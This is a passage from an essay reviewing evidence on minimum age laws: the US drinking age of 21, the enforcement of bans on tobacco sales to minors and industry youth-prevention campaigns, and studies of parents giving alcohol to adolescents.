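Carpenter and Dobkin (2015), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Crime*, used data on nearly every arrest in California from 1979 to 2006 to calculate an arrest rate for each of the 1,460 days of age between the nineteenth and twenty-third birthdays. They fitted a separate curve on each side of 21 and adjusted for each birthday and the day after it. Just below 21, there were 1,543.1 arrests per 10,000 people per year. At 21, the rate jumped by 90.3, or 5.9%.

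Arrests for driving under the influence rose by 26% and arrests for drunkenness by 29%. Assaults and robberies rose by smaller amounts, and property crime by less still. The total understates the change in behaviour because a person of 21 may legally possess alcohol, so police made 64.9 fewer arrests per 10,000 for breaches of the liquor laws. Without that fall, the increase would have been about 155 per 10,000.

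Carpenter and Dobkin (2017), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States*, found that emergency department visits also rise at 21, by 71.3 per 10,000 people per year, and hospital admissions by 8.4. The increase was mainly in injuries and alcohol-related conditions among young men. Chalfin, Hansen and Ryley, in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Crime Victimization*, found that people also become more likely to be victims of crime at 21, especially sexual assault. They found no such jump at other birthdays, so birthday celebrations are unlikely to be the cause.

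Californians can buy handguns as well as alcohol from the age of 21, and handguns feature in 41% of robberies. Guns can hardly explain the rise in drunk driving, but they may explain part of the rise in violence, and perhaps in suicide. DeSimone, in *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, repeated the test on more recent deaths. He found large effects on deaths with alcohol on the record and small, insignificant effects on other deaths. The jump in suicides had shrunk considerably, and gun suicides had accounted for it throughout. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* raises a different worry, that people of about 21 may be leaving education and starting full-time jobs. Few people do so in the week of their birthday, though, so this could produce a gradual change but probably not a sudden jump.

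A more serious difficulty is that the method measures the effect of gaining legal access at 21, not the effect of setting the drinking age at 18. Miron and Tetelbaum note that deaths might jump at whatever age people first gain easy access to alcohol. If so, a drinking age of 18 would move the jump to 18 without saving any lives. Carpenter and Dobkin reply that very few people have their first drink at 21, and that the rise in arrests lasts for at least a year. If inexperience were the cause, the arrest rate should fall back quickly as people learned to handle alcohol.

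Evidence on adults also suggests that the law does more than postpone the harm. Kaestner and Yarnoff (2011), in *Long Term Effects of Minimum Legal Drinking Age Laws*, compared adults who had lived under different laws when they were 18 to 20. Men who could always drink legally at those ages later drank 20% to 30% more than men who never could, and had 10% more fatal accidents. There was no meaningful difference among women. The results for men are the opposite of what we would expect if early legal drinking taught them to drink safely.

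According to Conversable Economist, Carpenter and Dobkin also roughly calculated that each drink taken by someone aged 18 to 20 does about $15 of expected harm to the drinker and $2.63 to everyone else. So about 85% of the harm falls on the drinker. This weakens the reply to the argument from consistent adulthood, because protecting other people is only a small part of what the age limit achieves. Anyone who also counts the protection of drinkers themselves has to defend some paternalism towards adults. The best defence is probably that young drinkers badly underestimate the harm to themselves. On Mill's view, the law should respect the choice of someone who knows the risk and drinks anyway.

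### The states that moved first

Miron and Tetelbaum went back to comparing states, using data on traffic deaths from 1976 to 2005. They used a form of difference-in-differences that also allowed each state its own long-term trend. Like most earlier studies, they first found that a drinking age of 21 reduced traffic deaths among people aged 18 to 20. The reduction was 8% to 11%, depending on what else they took into account.

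They then grouped the states by when each adopted the limit, and most of the effect disappeared. When they left out the four earliest adopters, Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey, the estimate fell to 3.5% and was no longer statistically significant. For states that changed after 1984, mostly under pressure from Congress, the estimate was 0.8%. Of the 38 states that raised the age, six had a significant fall in deaths and four had a significant rise.

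Even in the early states, the benefit did not seem to last. Deaths fell by 16.7% in the year of the change, but they were only about 5% lower in the next two years, and after that there was no reduction. Miron and Tetelbaum suggest that the new law cut young people off from their suppliers and that they soon found others. They also doubt that the law caused all of the initial fall. In a state that raises its drinking age unprompted, people may have already turned against drunk driving, or the police may be keen to enforce the rules, and neither may be true of a state that acts to keep its highway money.

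Grant reached a similar conclusion about early adopters. When he added the states in the order they acted, the estimated effect fell from about 10% to less than 5%. This is a good reason to distrust predictions based on the first places to adopt any law.

The estimate of 0.8% for the late states is weaker evidence that the drinking age does nothing. It is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 6%, which includes the fall of 6% or 7% that other recent studies typically find. Blood borders may also have distorted the comparison. When a late state raised its age, teenagers from neighbouring states could no longer drive there to drink, and deaths may have fallen on both sides of the border. If the neighbour served as the comparison, the estimate would have understated the law's effect.

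The birthday studies also cast doubt on the claim that the effect fades. California has had a drinking age of 21 since 1933, which gave its teenagers plenty of time to find other suppliers. Yet between 1979 and 2006, arrests there still jumped when people turned 21, which would not have happened if the limit had stopped restricting anyone. The evidence as a whole suggests that a drinking age of 21 prevents some deaths among people aged 18 to 20, but probably only about half as many as Congress was led to expect.

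### Whether the limit drives drinking underground

Opposition revived in the universities, where most students on many campuses are too young to drink legally. In 2006, according to Boston University, Choose Responsibility called for the repeal of the 1984 Act so that states could return to a drinking age of 18. Two years later it brought college presidents together in the Amethyst Initiative. More than 100 eventually signed its statement, which asked for a new public debate about the drinking age. They mainly argued that the limit makes drinking more dangerous. In their view, students who cannot order a beer in a bar drink spirits quickly in a locked bedroom, where no sober adult is watching, and nobody can teach them moderation because they are not supposed to drink at all.

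If the limit pushed young people out of bars and into private rooms, private drinking should have increased when states raised the age. Wagenaar and Toomey list several studies that looked for such a shift among high-school students and undergraduates, and those that tested it found no significant change. Three studies also tested whether teenagers turned to marijuana or other illegal drugs instead, and found no significant change either.

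Surveys in California show a sudden increase in binge drinking at 21, contrary to the prediction that it becomes less common once people can drink openly. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking* describes a study in which college students from states with a drinking age of 18 drank more than those from states with an age of 21. This does not support the prediction that students who grew up with the higher limit arrive at college less able to handle alcohol.

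The presidents had a stronger case if they meant only that the law does little good on campus. Wagenaar and Toomey found 64 analyses of college students, six of which met their standard for quality. None of the six showed a significant effect in either direction, and four sampled only one university. Older students live alongside younger ones and can buy alcohol for them, so the limit could plausibly work less well there than elsewhere. But this does not show that the limit causes the dangerous drinking.

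William DeJong and Jason Blanchette answered the presidents in 2014 with *Case Closed*, a review of the research published since 2006. WGBH's *Legal Drinking Age of 21 Saves Lives Even Though It's Flouted* (2014) reports that they found the limit reduces under-age drinking, drunk driving and crashes. DeJong admitted that people may find it hard to justify a law that is mostly ignored, but thought the weight of the evidence favoured keeping it. The review's title claims too much, because uncertainty remains about the size of the effect and about college students, and no study of crashes can settle whether the state should protect adults from themselves. But the evidence is heavily against the presidents on the narrower question of whether a lower age would make young people drink more safely.

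The Amethyst Initiative eventually faded from the news. Filter, an online magazine about drug policy, mentions a public quarrel between its leader, John McCardell, and mothers whose children had died, which probably hurt the campaign.

Some of its supporters pointed to Europe, where they said teenagers learn moderation because they may drink earlier. Wagenaar and Toomey call this a myth. In 1990 the average person drank 12.7 litres of alcohol a year in France and 8.7 in Italy, compared with 7.5 in the United States, and both European countries had higher death rates from cirrhosis. These figures contradict the claim that Europeans drink safely, but they don't show what effect a drinking age has, because they cover people of all ages in countries that differ in many other ways.

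### Other countries and younger teenagers

Legal changes outside the United States should provide a better comparison. New Zealand lowered its purchase age from 20 to 18 in 1999, when cars were safer and attitudes to drunk driving stricter than in 1970s America. Lithuania raised its purchase age from 18 to 20 in 2018.

Lithuania shows how difficult it can be to isolate the effect of an age limit. *Alcohol control policies add to secular trends in all-cause mortality rates* examined deaths there up to 2018 and found significant falls after the country tightened its alcohol policies in 2009 and 2017. After the 2017 measures, the significant fall was among people aged 30 to 39, which an age limit of 20 cannot explain. The study also left out the 18- and 19-year-olds whom the new limit affected, because its youngest group started at 20.

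The 2025 Finnish study *Alcohol Policy in Adolescence and Subsequent Alcohol-attributable Hospitalizations and Mortality* has a similar limitation but followed people for much longer, tracing those born from 1950 onwards until they were 54. Finland had a liberal alcohol policy until it introduced stricter rules between 1975 and 1977. Among men born from 1950 to 1957, who mostly turned 18 before the change, alcohol led to between 95 and 102 hospitalisations per 1,000. The figure was 89 for men born in 1958, who were 17 at the time of the reform, and 83 for those born in 1962, who were 13. Deaths followed a similar pattern. The gradual decline suggests that the conditions in which boys grow up may affect their drinking for decades. But the reform tightened alcohol policy more widely, and men born later differed in other ways, so the study does not show what an age limit would do alone.

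Much less is known about people under 18, although most age limits are meant to protect them. Defenders of 21 expect them to benefit because teenagers usually get alcohol from slightly older friends. When the drinking age rises from 18 to 21, a sixteen-year-old can no longer ask a classmate to buy it for her and has to know someone who has left school. Wagenaar and Toomey, who had seen only the abstract, list a 1989 Florida study in which the share of drinkers fell among both seventh-graders (about 12 or 13 years old) and high-school seniors. In Massachusetts, Smith and colleagues found no significant change in how much sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds drank after the state raised its drinking age, though fewer reported driving after drinking.

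Miron and Tetelbaum found that deaths among drivers aged 17 and under rose by about 9% when states raised the drinking age to 21. They offer several explanations, including that police who have to watch everyone under 21 may pay less attention to seventeen-year-olds, and that a seventeen-year-old who would have waited one year to drink legally may refuse to wait four. They did not test these explanations, and the result conflicts with the surveys in Florida and Massachusetts.

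## Enforcing tobacco sales laws and appealing to parents, 1984 to 2006

American shopkeepers enforced the minimum age for tobacco no more strictly than the drinking age. *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the federal government on health, cites 13 studies in which researchers sent minors into shops to ask for cigarettes. On average, 67% of the minors bought some. Federal officials estimated that about three-quarters of the country's million tobacco outlets sold to minors.

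Police gave bans on tobacco sales to minors a low priority, and judges were reluctant to impose criminal penalties for selling a packet of cigarettes. Most fines ran from $100 to $500, which a merchant could treat as a cost of doing business. Shopkeepers also knew that a child they turned away could buy cigarettes at another shop or from a vending machine. Louisiana repealed its sale ban in 1942, partly because nobody enforced it, and Wisconsin did the same in 1955 on the grounds that unenforced laws breed disrespect for authority. As late as 1992, the federal health department's inspector general found only two states that enforced their laws.

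### An addiction that begins in childhood

The reformers of the 1880s had worried about boys' growth and morals. After the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded in 1988 that nicotine is addictive, attention turned to the age at which people become addicted. The Institute of Medicine reported that the average smoker first tried a cigarette at 14 and a half, and that 71% of people who had ever smoked daily were smoking daily by 18.

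These figures damaged the tobacco companies' usual defence, that smoking is an adult's free choice. If most smokers have the habit before they come of age, Mill's exception for the young covers the decision to start, which matters most. The figures also gave the age limit a more ambitious purpose, since few adults take up smoking. A law that kept people from starting until 18 might keep many from ever starting, though those who would have started at 15 might start at 18 instead.

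In 1992 Congress passed the Synar Amendment, named after Representative Mike Synar of Oklahoma, which required every state to ban tobacco sales to under-18s and enforce the ban. Like the drinking-age law of 1984, it put states' federal funding at risk. A state that failed to comply could lose 10% of its grant for preventing and treating drug and alcohol abuse in the first year, rising to 40% by the fourth. Draft regulations called for states to make unannounced inspections of a random sample of shops each year and to reduce illegal sales to 20% of attempts by 1997. The Institute of Medicine objected that states could not spend the grant's programme money on enforcement and that, because they measured their own success, they could protect their grants by measuring badly.

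The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further in 1996, when it classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. On that basis, it issued a national rule that banned sales to under-18s, made shops check the photo identification of customers under 27, and restricted vending machines, self-service displays and advertising. David Kessler, the agency's commissioner, called smoking a paediatric disease.

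The companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. The majority accepted that smoking was a grave danger to the young. But it reasoned that if the FDA regulated cigarettes as a drug or device, it would have to ban them because they were so dangerous. Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, so the majority concluded that it could not have meant to put them under the FDA. The decision concerned only the agency's powers, so the states' age limits remained in force. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in a 2009 Act, which also banned sales to under-18s nationally, according to the American Cancer Society's *Restricting Access to Youth*.

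### What the enforcement trials found

Supporters of enforcement pointed to a few small towns. Woodridge, Illinois, licensed its tobacco shops, sent in under-age buyers to test them and penalised the shops that sold. Illegal sales fell from 70% of attempts to less than 5% in a year and a half. The share of seventh- and eighth-graders who called themselves smokers fell from 16% to 5%. In Leominster, Massachusetts, the share of pupils who smoked fell from 22.8% to 15.8% over two years of enforcement.

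Neither study had a comparison group, so some other change may have caused these falls. A third early study found no consistent benefit. According to DePaul University's *Do Reductions in Access Influence Youth Smoking?*, Hinds found that a year after test purchases began, regular tobacco use had fallen from 22% to 14% among 14- and 15-year-olds but risen from 31% to 35% among 16- and 17-year-olds.

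Rigotti and colleagues published a more demanding test in 1997. Three Massachusetts communities enforced the law for two years, while three similar communities did not. Every six months, minors working for the researchers tried to buy tobacco from every shop. The researchers also surveyed high-school pupils each year, collecting 22,021 responses in all. By the end, 82% of merchants in the enforcing communities obeyed the law, compared with 45% in the others. Yet pupils under 18 reported only a small drop in their ability to buy tobacco, and they smoked as much as before. DePaul University notes that pupils in both groups of communities still found tobacco easy to get. These results seriously undermined the federal policy, because the enforcing communities had already met the Synar target.

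*The effects of community policies to reduce youth access to tobacco* (Forster, Murray and colleagues, 1998) reported a randomised trial in 14 Minnesota communities. In seven of them, organisers spent 32 months persuading residents, merchants and officials to tighten and enforce local rules. According to DePaul University, daily smoking was 4.7% lower in these communities than in the others. Random assignment makes this result more convincing than one from a comparison of matched towns. But the organisers also mobilised whole communities against teenage smoking, so part of the benefit may have come from changed attitudes.

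Fichtenberg and Glantz (2002) combined the available studies in *Youth Access Interventions Do Not Affect Youth Smoking*. According to a later review, *Preventing Smoking in Young People*, their main estimate was that the share of teenagers who had smoked in the past month was 1.5 percentage points lower in communities that restricted access, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 points lower to about 3 points higher. They also found no evidence that teenagers smoked less where more merchants obeyed the law.

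The title of their paper claims more than this estimate supports. The interval does not rule out a fall of six points, which would be a great success for any policy. The combined studies showed that nobody had yet demonstrated a benefit, which is a good reason to doubt the Synar policy but doesn't prove that it failed.

### The reply that enforcement must be nearly complete

Joseph DiFranza, a doctor who had studied Leominster, replied that most of the failed programmes had never cut off the supply. In a town with 50 tobacco shops, if 82% obey the law, nine still sell to minors, and teenage smokers soon learn which nine. Test buyers visit all the shops, but real smokers go back to the ones that serve them, so measured compliance can improve greatly while buying cigarettes becomes only a little harder. This explanation fits Rigotti's trial, where pupils said much the same.

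DiFranza (2011), in *Which interventions against the sale of tobacco to minors*, concluded that enforcement programmes reduce smoking when they disrupt sales. This is hard to disprove unless researchers measure disruption separately, because anyone can explain away a failed programme by saying that it did not disrupt sales enough. Fichtenberg and Glantz had looked for a threshold of compliance above which smoking falls, and did not find one.

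The best evidence for DiFranza's position came from the national programme. DiFranza, Savageau and Fletcher (2009), in *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking*, analysed a 2003 survey of 16,244 tenth-graders, most of them 15 or 16. Average compliance in the surveyed states had risen from 77.2% in 1997 to 87.6% in 2003. Each additional percentage point of compliance in a pupil's state was associated with 2% lower odds of smoking daily. DiFranza and colleagues multiplied this 2% by the 10.4-point rise to estimate that enforcement had cut the odds by 20.8%. Compounding the reductions instead gives 19%, with a confidence interval of about 10% to 35%. By the paper's method, higher cigarette prices had cut the odds by 47%.

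The study compared states that differed in many ways, and states whose voters disliked smoking may have enforced the law more strictly. DiFranza and colleagues partly answered this objection by adjusting for cigarette prices, which tend to be higher in such states, and the estimate barely changed. But their model assumed that each point of compliance has the same effect, so they could not use it to test for a threshold. Enforcement probably reduced daily smoking somewhat where states kept it up for years, but raising prices seems to have reduced it more.

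Enforcement was difficult to sustain. In Massachusetts, the rate of illegal tobacco sales to minors fell from 48% to 8%, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American pressure group. The rate more than tripled after the state cut its tobacco control budget and carried out fewer checks.

### Cigarettes from friends and relatives

Both sides knew that shops were not minors' only source of cigarettes. DiFranza and colleagues say that only 1% of young smokers buy their first cigarette. Beginners get cigarettes from friends, and teenagers usually start buying their own once they smoke every day. As shops became stricter in the late 1990s, fewer high-school smokers bought cigarettes over the counter and more gave money to someone else to buy them. California Healthline's *Restricting Tobacco Sales Does Not Impact Youth Smoking, Study Finds* (2002) reports that others used fake identification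 or shoplifted.

Stanton Glantz thought this substitution made the laws a waste of time. He told HealthDay, a health news service, that it "doesn't really take a lot of cigarettes to get somebody started". Even a large fall in sales might leave enough cigarettes for beginners to share. He wanted to spend the money on smoke-free workplaces and higher taxes instead.

DiFranza drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that daily smokers who buy cigarettes also supply their friends, and share less when buying takes more effort. Enforcement should therefore reduce daily smoking first, and experimentation only later and indirectly. In his national study, compliance predicted daily smoking but had no significant relationship with whether pupils had ever tried tobacco. This fits his account, and also supports Glantz's narrower point that sale bans do little to stop teenagers from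 trying a first cigarette.

A ban on selling tobacco to minors does not stop an older brother from handing over a packet of cigarettes. A ban on supplying minors would forbid this, but it would raise the same problems of enforcement and family privacy as Parliament's rules on children and beer.

### Fining the young smoker

States could also penalise teenagers directly, and at least 21 had some kind of possession ban by 1994. Supporters argued that a fine might deter young smokers, and that punishing only the shop makes smoking seem trivial.

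The Institute of Medicine recommended repealing these bans. It considered criminal penalties grossly disproportionate and predicted that prosecutors would rarely seek them and judges rarely impose them. It also said that forbidding minors to buy tobacco makes it harder to use them as test buyers. The tobacco companies seem to have understood this. According to *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2012), from the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, DiFranza and Godshall found that state bills backed by the industry would have banned purchases by minors. Other provisions stopped towns from passing stricter laws than the state's, or let merchants escape punishment unless they had meant to sell to a minor.

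Critics objected mainly that possession bans shift the blame from tobacco companies and shops to children. This is a strong objection if smoking is an addiction that adults profit from, because the law would then punish the victim. Lord Herschell had made much the same point about young gamblers in 1892.

Possession bans may reduce smoking even if they are unfair. Jason, Pokorny and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of Youth Tobacco Access and Possession Policy Interventions*, randomly assigned 24 towns to two groups. Both groups enforced the sale ban, but only one also enforced penalties against minors. The share of pupils who smoked 20 or more cigarettes a day rose significantly more in the towns that did not penalise minors. Related work from the trial found that smoking in general also rose more slowly where towns enforced the penalties. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most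 sale bans, but it comes from a single trial and doesn't show what a possession ban would do on its own. People who oppose these laws as unfair should weigh that objection against a possible increase in smoking if the laws are dropped.

### The industry turns to parents

The tobacco companies had meanwhile begun campaigns against teenage smoking. In 1984 the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying organisation, worked with the National Association of State Boards of Education to distribute a booklet called *Helping Youth Decide*. It advised parents to talk with their children and teach them to make responsible decisions, but gave no specific advice on preventing tobacco use. The association withdrew in 1988 after disagreements over content.

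Later booklets similarly described smoking as an adult decision and said little or nothing about addiction, serious illness or advertising. They did not tell parents that giving up smoking themselves might help. DeBon and Klesges asked seventh-graders in Memphis to rate the approach of one Tobacco Institute brochure against that of the American Lung Association, a health charity. The pupils thought the charity's approach was more effective on six of seven topics and preferred the industry's only on the message that smoking is illegal for minors.

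The industry also ran programmes for shops. The Tobacco Institute's "It's the Law", launched in 1990, supplied stickers and training materials. In a Massachusetts study the following year, only seven of 156 retailers were taking part, and six of them were willing to sell to minors. A larger study with 480 purchase attempts found that shops in such programmes sold to minors as often as other shops. In 1995 Philip Morris promised to withhold certain payments from retailers caught selling to minors, and two years later it had penalised 16 retailers.

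Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release internal documents, which show what they hoped to gain from their youth programmes. Around 1982, a confidential Tobacco Institute presentation suggested that a youth programme "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry". Youth Today's *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs* (2002) reports that Philip Morris proposed to judge the success of its own programmes partly by new laws that favoured the industry and a "reduction in legislation introduced and passed restricting or banning our sales". In a 1992 report, the Tobacco Institute said that it paid convenience-store groups to watch for local tobacco bills and help defeat them, and that "It's the Law" was useful in this work. The industry later cited its programmes as a reason the FDA's rule was unnecessary.

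Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Glantz studied these documents and concluded that the programmes did more harm than good and that the industry should not run or fund them, according to Glantz's university (UCSF, 2002). Glantz was a determined opponent of the industry, but the quotations come from the companies' own papers and are hard to interpret as innocent. They are evidence about the motives of executives and lobbyists, and some of the people who wrote the booklets may have been sincere. Bad motives for advising parents to talk to their children about smoking also do not make the advice bad.

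The companies wanted parents to prevent youth smoking so that legislators would demand less of manufacturers and shops, not because they were defending parents' freedom to let their children smoke. Critics now say technology firms use the same tactic. Parents' authority over their children doesn't imply that sellers have no duties. The industry was meanwhile helping to weaken the sale bans that support parents who object to smoking, and its campaigns withheld facts about addiction that any parent would need to make a good decision.

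### Advertisements aimed at parents

Philip Morris ran television campaigns against youth smoking. "Think. Don't Smoke", aimed at children aged 10 to 14, ran from 1998 to 2002. "Talk. They'll Listen", which urged parents to discuss smoking with their children, ran from 1999 to 2006. The company told a court that it had spent $657 million on youth smoking prevention between 1998 and 2004.

In *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising* (2006), Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues combined television ratings from 75 American media markets with school surveys of 103,172 pupils. For each market, they calculated how many of the industry's advertisements the average young person had seen in the four months before the survey. They compared pupils' beliefs and behaviour, adjusting for tobacco policies, other anti-smoking advertisements and differences between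 individuals and places.

The advertisements aimed at young people had little relationship with smoking. Among pupils in grades 10 and 12, who are mostly between 15 and 18, each additional viewing of an advertisement aimed at parents was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month. As viewings increased, pupils were also more likely to approve of smoking and to intend to smoke, and less likely to think it harmful. If 20% of pupils in an area smoked, 12% higher odds would raise the share to about 22%.

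That is a surprisingly large effect for one more viewing of an advertisement, which is a reason for caution. Philip Morris may have bought more airtime in places where teenagers were already more inclined to smoke, and the study's adjustments may not have removed such differences. Wakefield and colleagues suggested that older teenagers see themselves as independent and so reject a message that treats their parents as the authority. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not measure whether parents who saw the advertisements talked to their children more, so the study is not evidence that parents should avoid talking about smoking. It is strong evidence against the company's claim that the campaign helped.

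Research on the youth campaign was less damning. In *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) followed young people over time. Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke" became more likely to say they would smoke soon, but no more likely to start. Those who remembered "truth", an anti-smoking foundation's campaign attacking the tobacco industry's conduct, were less likely to start.

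HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* quotes Wakefield and colleagues on the court testimony of Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's prevention programmes. Levy admitted that the programmes aimed to delay smoking until 18, whereas public health campaigns try to persuade people never to start. Philip Morris withdrew its television advertisements for parents after the Wakefield study appeared, but continued to offer parents a brochure, *Raising Kids Who Don't Smoke*, on its website.

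## Alcohol given by parents: laws and studies since the 2000s

*Parental supply of alcohol to Australian minors* notes that most Western countries set a minimum age for buying alcohol but not for drinking it. Most tobacco laws work the same way, but few parents offer their children cigarettes. Many offer them wine or beer, so alcohol provides the most direct evidence of what happens when the law leaves the decision to parents.

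### What the law lets parents do

In England and Wales a parent may give alcohol at home to a child of five or over, because the 1908 ban on supplying alcohol covers only children under five. At 16 or 17, a young person may also drink beer, wine or cider with a meal in a pub if an adult buys it and stays at the table. In 2009 England's chief medical officer recommended an alcohol-free childhood, or at least no alcohol before 15, but parents are not legally required to follow this advice.

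American states differ in their laws on parents giving their children alcohol. Wisconsin has long let parents order a beer for a child of any age in a bar, if the bar is willing to serve it. Many other states let parents serve their own children only in private, and Alabama makes no exception for parents. Washington State, despite its reputation for strictness, lets parents give their children alcohol if a parent is present while the child drinks it.

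Germany bars under-16s from buying beer and wine or drinking them in public. But according to the family ministry (BMBFSFJ), an exception for "accompanied drinking" lets 14- and 15-year-olds do both if a parent or another person with legal custody is with them. An older brother does not count, and the exception does not cover spirits. This consent rule is easy to check because the parent must be present.

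Lawmakers give adults much less freedom to let other people's children drink. Many American states and towns have "social host" laws, which penalise an adult who lets minors drink at a party in his house. Several Australian states have made it an offence to give a minor alcohol in a private home without a parent's consent, and Victoria's law took effect in 2011. The Australian laws strengthen parents' authority, because a mother who forbids her son to drink no longer has to rely on the goodwill of his friends' parents. Social host laws can overrule parents, because a host may be breaking the law even if every guest's parents have agreed.

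### The belief that supervision teaches moderation

Many parents who supply alcohol do so deliberately. In the interviews reported in *Understanding conversations about alcohol between parents and their 15–17 year olds*, most parents had not banned alcohol outright, and many thought a ban would only make it more exciting. One mother of a 15-year-old girl thought allowing a single drink would "take away that taboo". *Prevalence of parental supply of alcohol to minors* found widespread support among parents for introducing alcohol at home to teach responsible drinking. According to *Australian parents' attitudes, perceptions and supply of alcohol to adolescents*, estimates of the share of minors who get alcohol from their parents range from 7% to 60%, partly because researchers ask the question in different ways.

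If these parents are right, children who start with small amounts under supervision should have less reason to get alcohol from friends, and should later drink less heavily and come to less harm. The American college presidents who questioned the drinking age of 21 made a similar argument about students. The evidence against the presidents' argument does not settle whether these parents are right, because young people may learn moderation better from a parent at home than in a bar.

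### Washington and Victoria

McMorris, Catalano and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Family Factors and Supervised Alcohol Use on Adolescent Alcohol Use and Harms*, tested the belief in two states with opposite policies. Officials in Washington State discouraged all under-age drinking, while those in Victoria, Australia, assumed that most teenagers would drink and preferred them to do it under supervision. The researchers surveyed 1,945 pupils every year from 2002 to 2004, starting in seventh grade, at about age 13.

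By eighth grade, 67% of the pupils in Victoria, Australia, had drunk alcohol with an adult present, compared with 35% in Washington State. A year later, 36% of the Victorian pupils reported harm from drinking, such as fights or blackouts, compared with 21% in Washington. This difference alone is weak evidence that supervised drinking led to more harm, since the two states differ in many other ways.

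Comparing pupils within each state is more useful. Those who had drunk under supervision in eighth grade reported more harm in ninth grade, and the relationship was about as strong in Victoria as in Washington. *Parental Supply of Alcohol in Childhood and Risky Drinking in Adolescence*, a review of such studies, gives the Washington–Victoria result as a correlation of 0.22, so supervised drinking accounts for only about 5% (0.22 squared) of the variation in harm between pupils. The relationship is modest, but it is the opposite of what parents expect. If supervision taught moderation, one would expect it to work best in Victoria, where it was normal and officially approved.

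The study provides less evidence about the law. Washington also allows parents to give their children alcohol, so the study did not compare a place that forbids this with one that permits it. The supervising adult was also not always a parent.

Researchers surveyed the same pupils again at 25. *Longitudinal Associations Between the Adolescent Family Environment and Young Adult Substance Use* reports that the Victorians scored higher on a questionnaire about problem drinking, while the Americans had more problems with cannabis. The Americans had already used more cannabis in ninth grade, and they had also been closer to their parents. Because the groups differed in so many ways, it is unclear how much of the Victorians' later drinking resulted from their parents giving them alcohol.

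### The Australian cohort

Mattick, Clare and colleagues (2018) followed individual families for longer in *Association of Parental Supply of Alcohol with Adolescent Drinking*, published in *The Lancet Public Health*. They recruited 1,927 children (average age 12.9) and their parents from schools in Sydney, Perth and Hobart, and surveyed them every year until the children were nearly 18. Each year they recorded whether a child had got alcohol from parents, other people, both or nobody, then looked at the child's drinking a year later.

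The odds of binge drinking the following year were 2.58 times as high for children who had got alcohol only from their parents as for children who had got it from nobody (95% confidence interval 1.96 to 3.41). The study defined binge drinking as more than four drinks on one occasion. The odds of harm from alcohol were 2.53 times as high, and the odds of symptoms of alcohol use disorder 2.51 times as high. These ratios compare odds, not probabilities. If 5% of the children with no supply binged, for example, odds 2.58 times as high would mean that about 12% of those supplied only by their parents did.

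For a parent who expects her son to drink anyway, the right comparison may be with teenagers who get alcohol from other people, not with those who get none. At the end of the study, 25% of the teenagers who got alcohol only from their parents reported binge drinking, compared with 62% of those who got it only from other people. An older American survey by Foley, Altman and colleagues (2004), *Adults' Approval and Adolescents' Alcohol Use*, likewise found less heavy drinking among young people who drank with their parents. *Association of supply sources of alcohol and alcohol-related harms in adolescent drinkers*, a survey of Thai pupils, found no clear relationship between supply by parents alone and harm. The odds ratio was 1.07, but the confidence interval of 0.52 to 2.18 does not rule out a doubling of the odds. For pupils supplied by friends or siblings, the odds of harm were nearly three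 times as high.

These comparisons offer little support for the parents' strategy, because most teenagers who got alcohol at home also got it elsewhere. Of the 916 Australian teenagers whose parents were supplying alcohol at the end of the study, 784 also got it from other people, and 81% of those 784 reported binge drinking. Children who had got alcohol only from their parents in one year were about twice as likely to get it from someone else the next year as children who had got none.

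A 2020 follow-up of the same cohort by Clare and colleagues, *The Overall Effect of Parental Supply of Alcohol Across Adolescence*, estimated that parents supplying alcohol in every year of early and middle adolescence, rather than in none, would make teenagers about 1.5 times as likely to binge afterwards and about 1.4 times as likely to come to harm. The risk was higher the earlier parents began. *Australian parents' attitudes, perceptions and supply of alcohol to adolescents* cites research linking even sips to later binge drinking, with a greater risk from whole drinks.

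### Whether the parents' supply is the cause

Parents who give their children alcohol probably drink more and set fewer rules than other parents, and their children may be bolder or have friends who drink. Any of these differences could lead to binge drinking even if the parents never supplied alcohol. A child's drinking may also lead parents to supply alcohol. A father who learns that his daughter drinks at parties may start giving her two cans of cider to take along, hoping she will avoid spirits. Researchers could then mistake his attempt to limit the harm for a cause of her drinking.

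Mattick and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by recording supply a year before the outcome and adjusting for differences such as how much the parents and the child's friends drank. But a girl who already drinks at 14 may prompt her father to buy her cider at 15, and she might have binged at 16 without it. Clare and colleagues used a method designed for causes that influence one another from year to year, and found a smaller but still clear effect. No statistical method can fully adjust for traits the survey missed or measured badly, which may include a child's appetite for risk. *Parental Supply of Alcohol in Childhood and Risky Drinking in Adolescence* combined six earlier studies and found twice the odds of later risky drinking among children whose parents gave them alcohol, but it warned that differences between families could have biased all six.

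Because it would be unethical to assign parents at random to give their children alcohol, researchers can instead test the effect of advising parents against it. In a Dutch trial, *Preventing Heavy Alcohol Use in Adolescents* (Koning and colleagues, 2009), schools with 3,490 first-year pupils were divided into four groups. One group encouraged parents to set strict rules about alcohol, one taught pupils self-control, one did both and one did neither. Only the combined programme clearly reduced weekly drinking. This suggests that strict rules can help, though perhaps only when children are also taught self-control. The trial tested advice about rules in general, so it gives only indirect evidence about the effects of parents giving their children alcohol.

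Drinking with parents does not seem to protect people in the longer term either. *Does the social context of early alcohol use affect alcohol-related harms*, which followed a national birth cohort into adulthood, found no clear reduction in alcohol problems among people who had drunk with their parents or at home as adolescents. This lack of protection is probably better established than harm. The evidence suggests that giving a teenager alcohol does some harm on average, but the size of that harm is uncertain, and a sip at a wedding may do almost none. The claim that the practice teaches moderation has very little support.

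### From a risk to a ban

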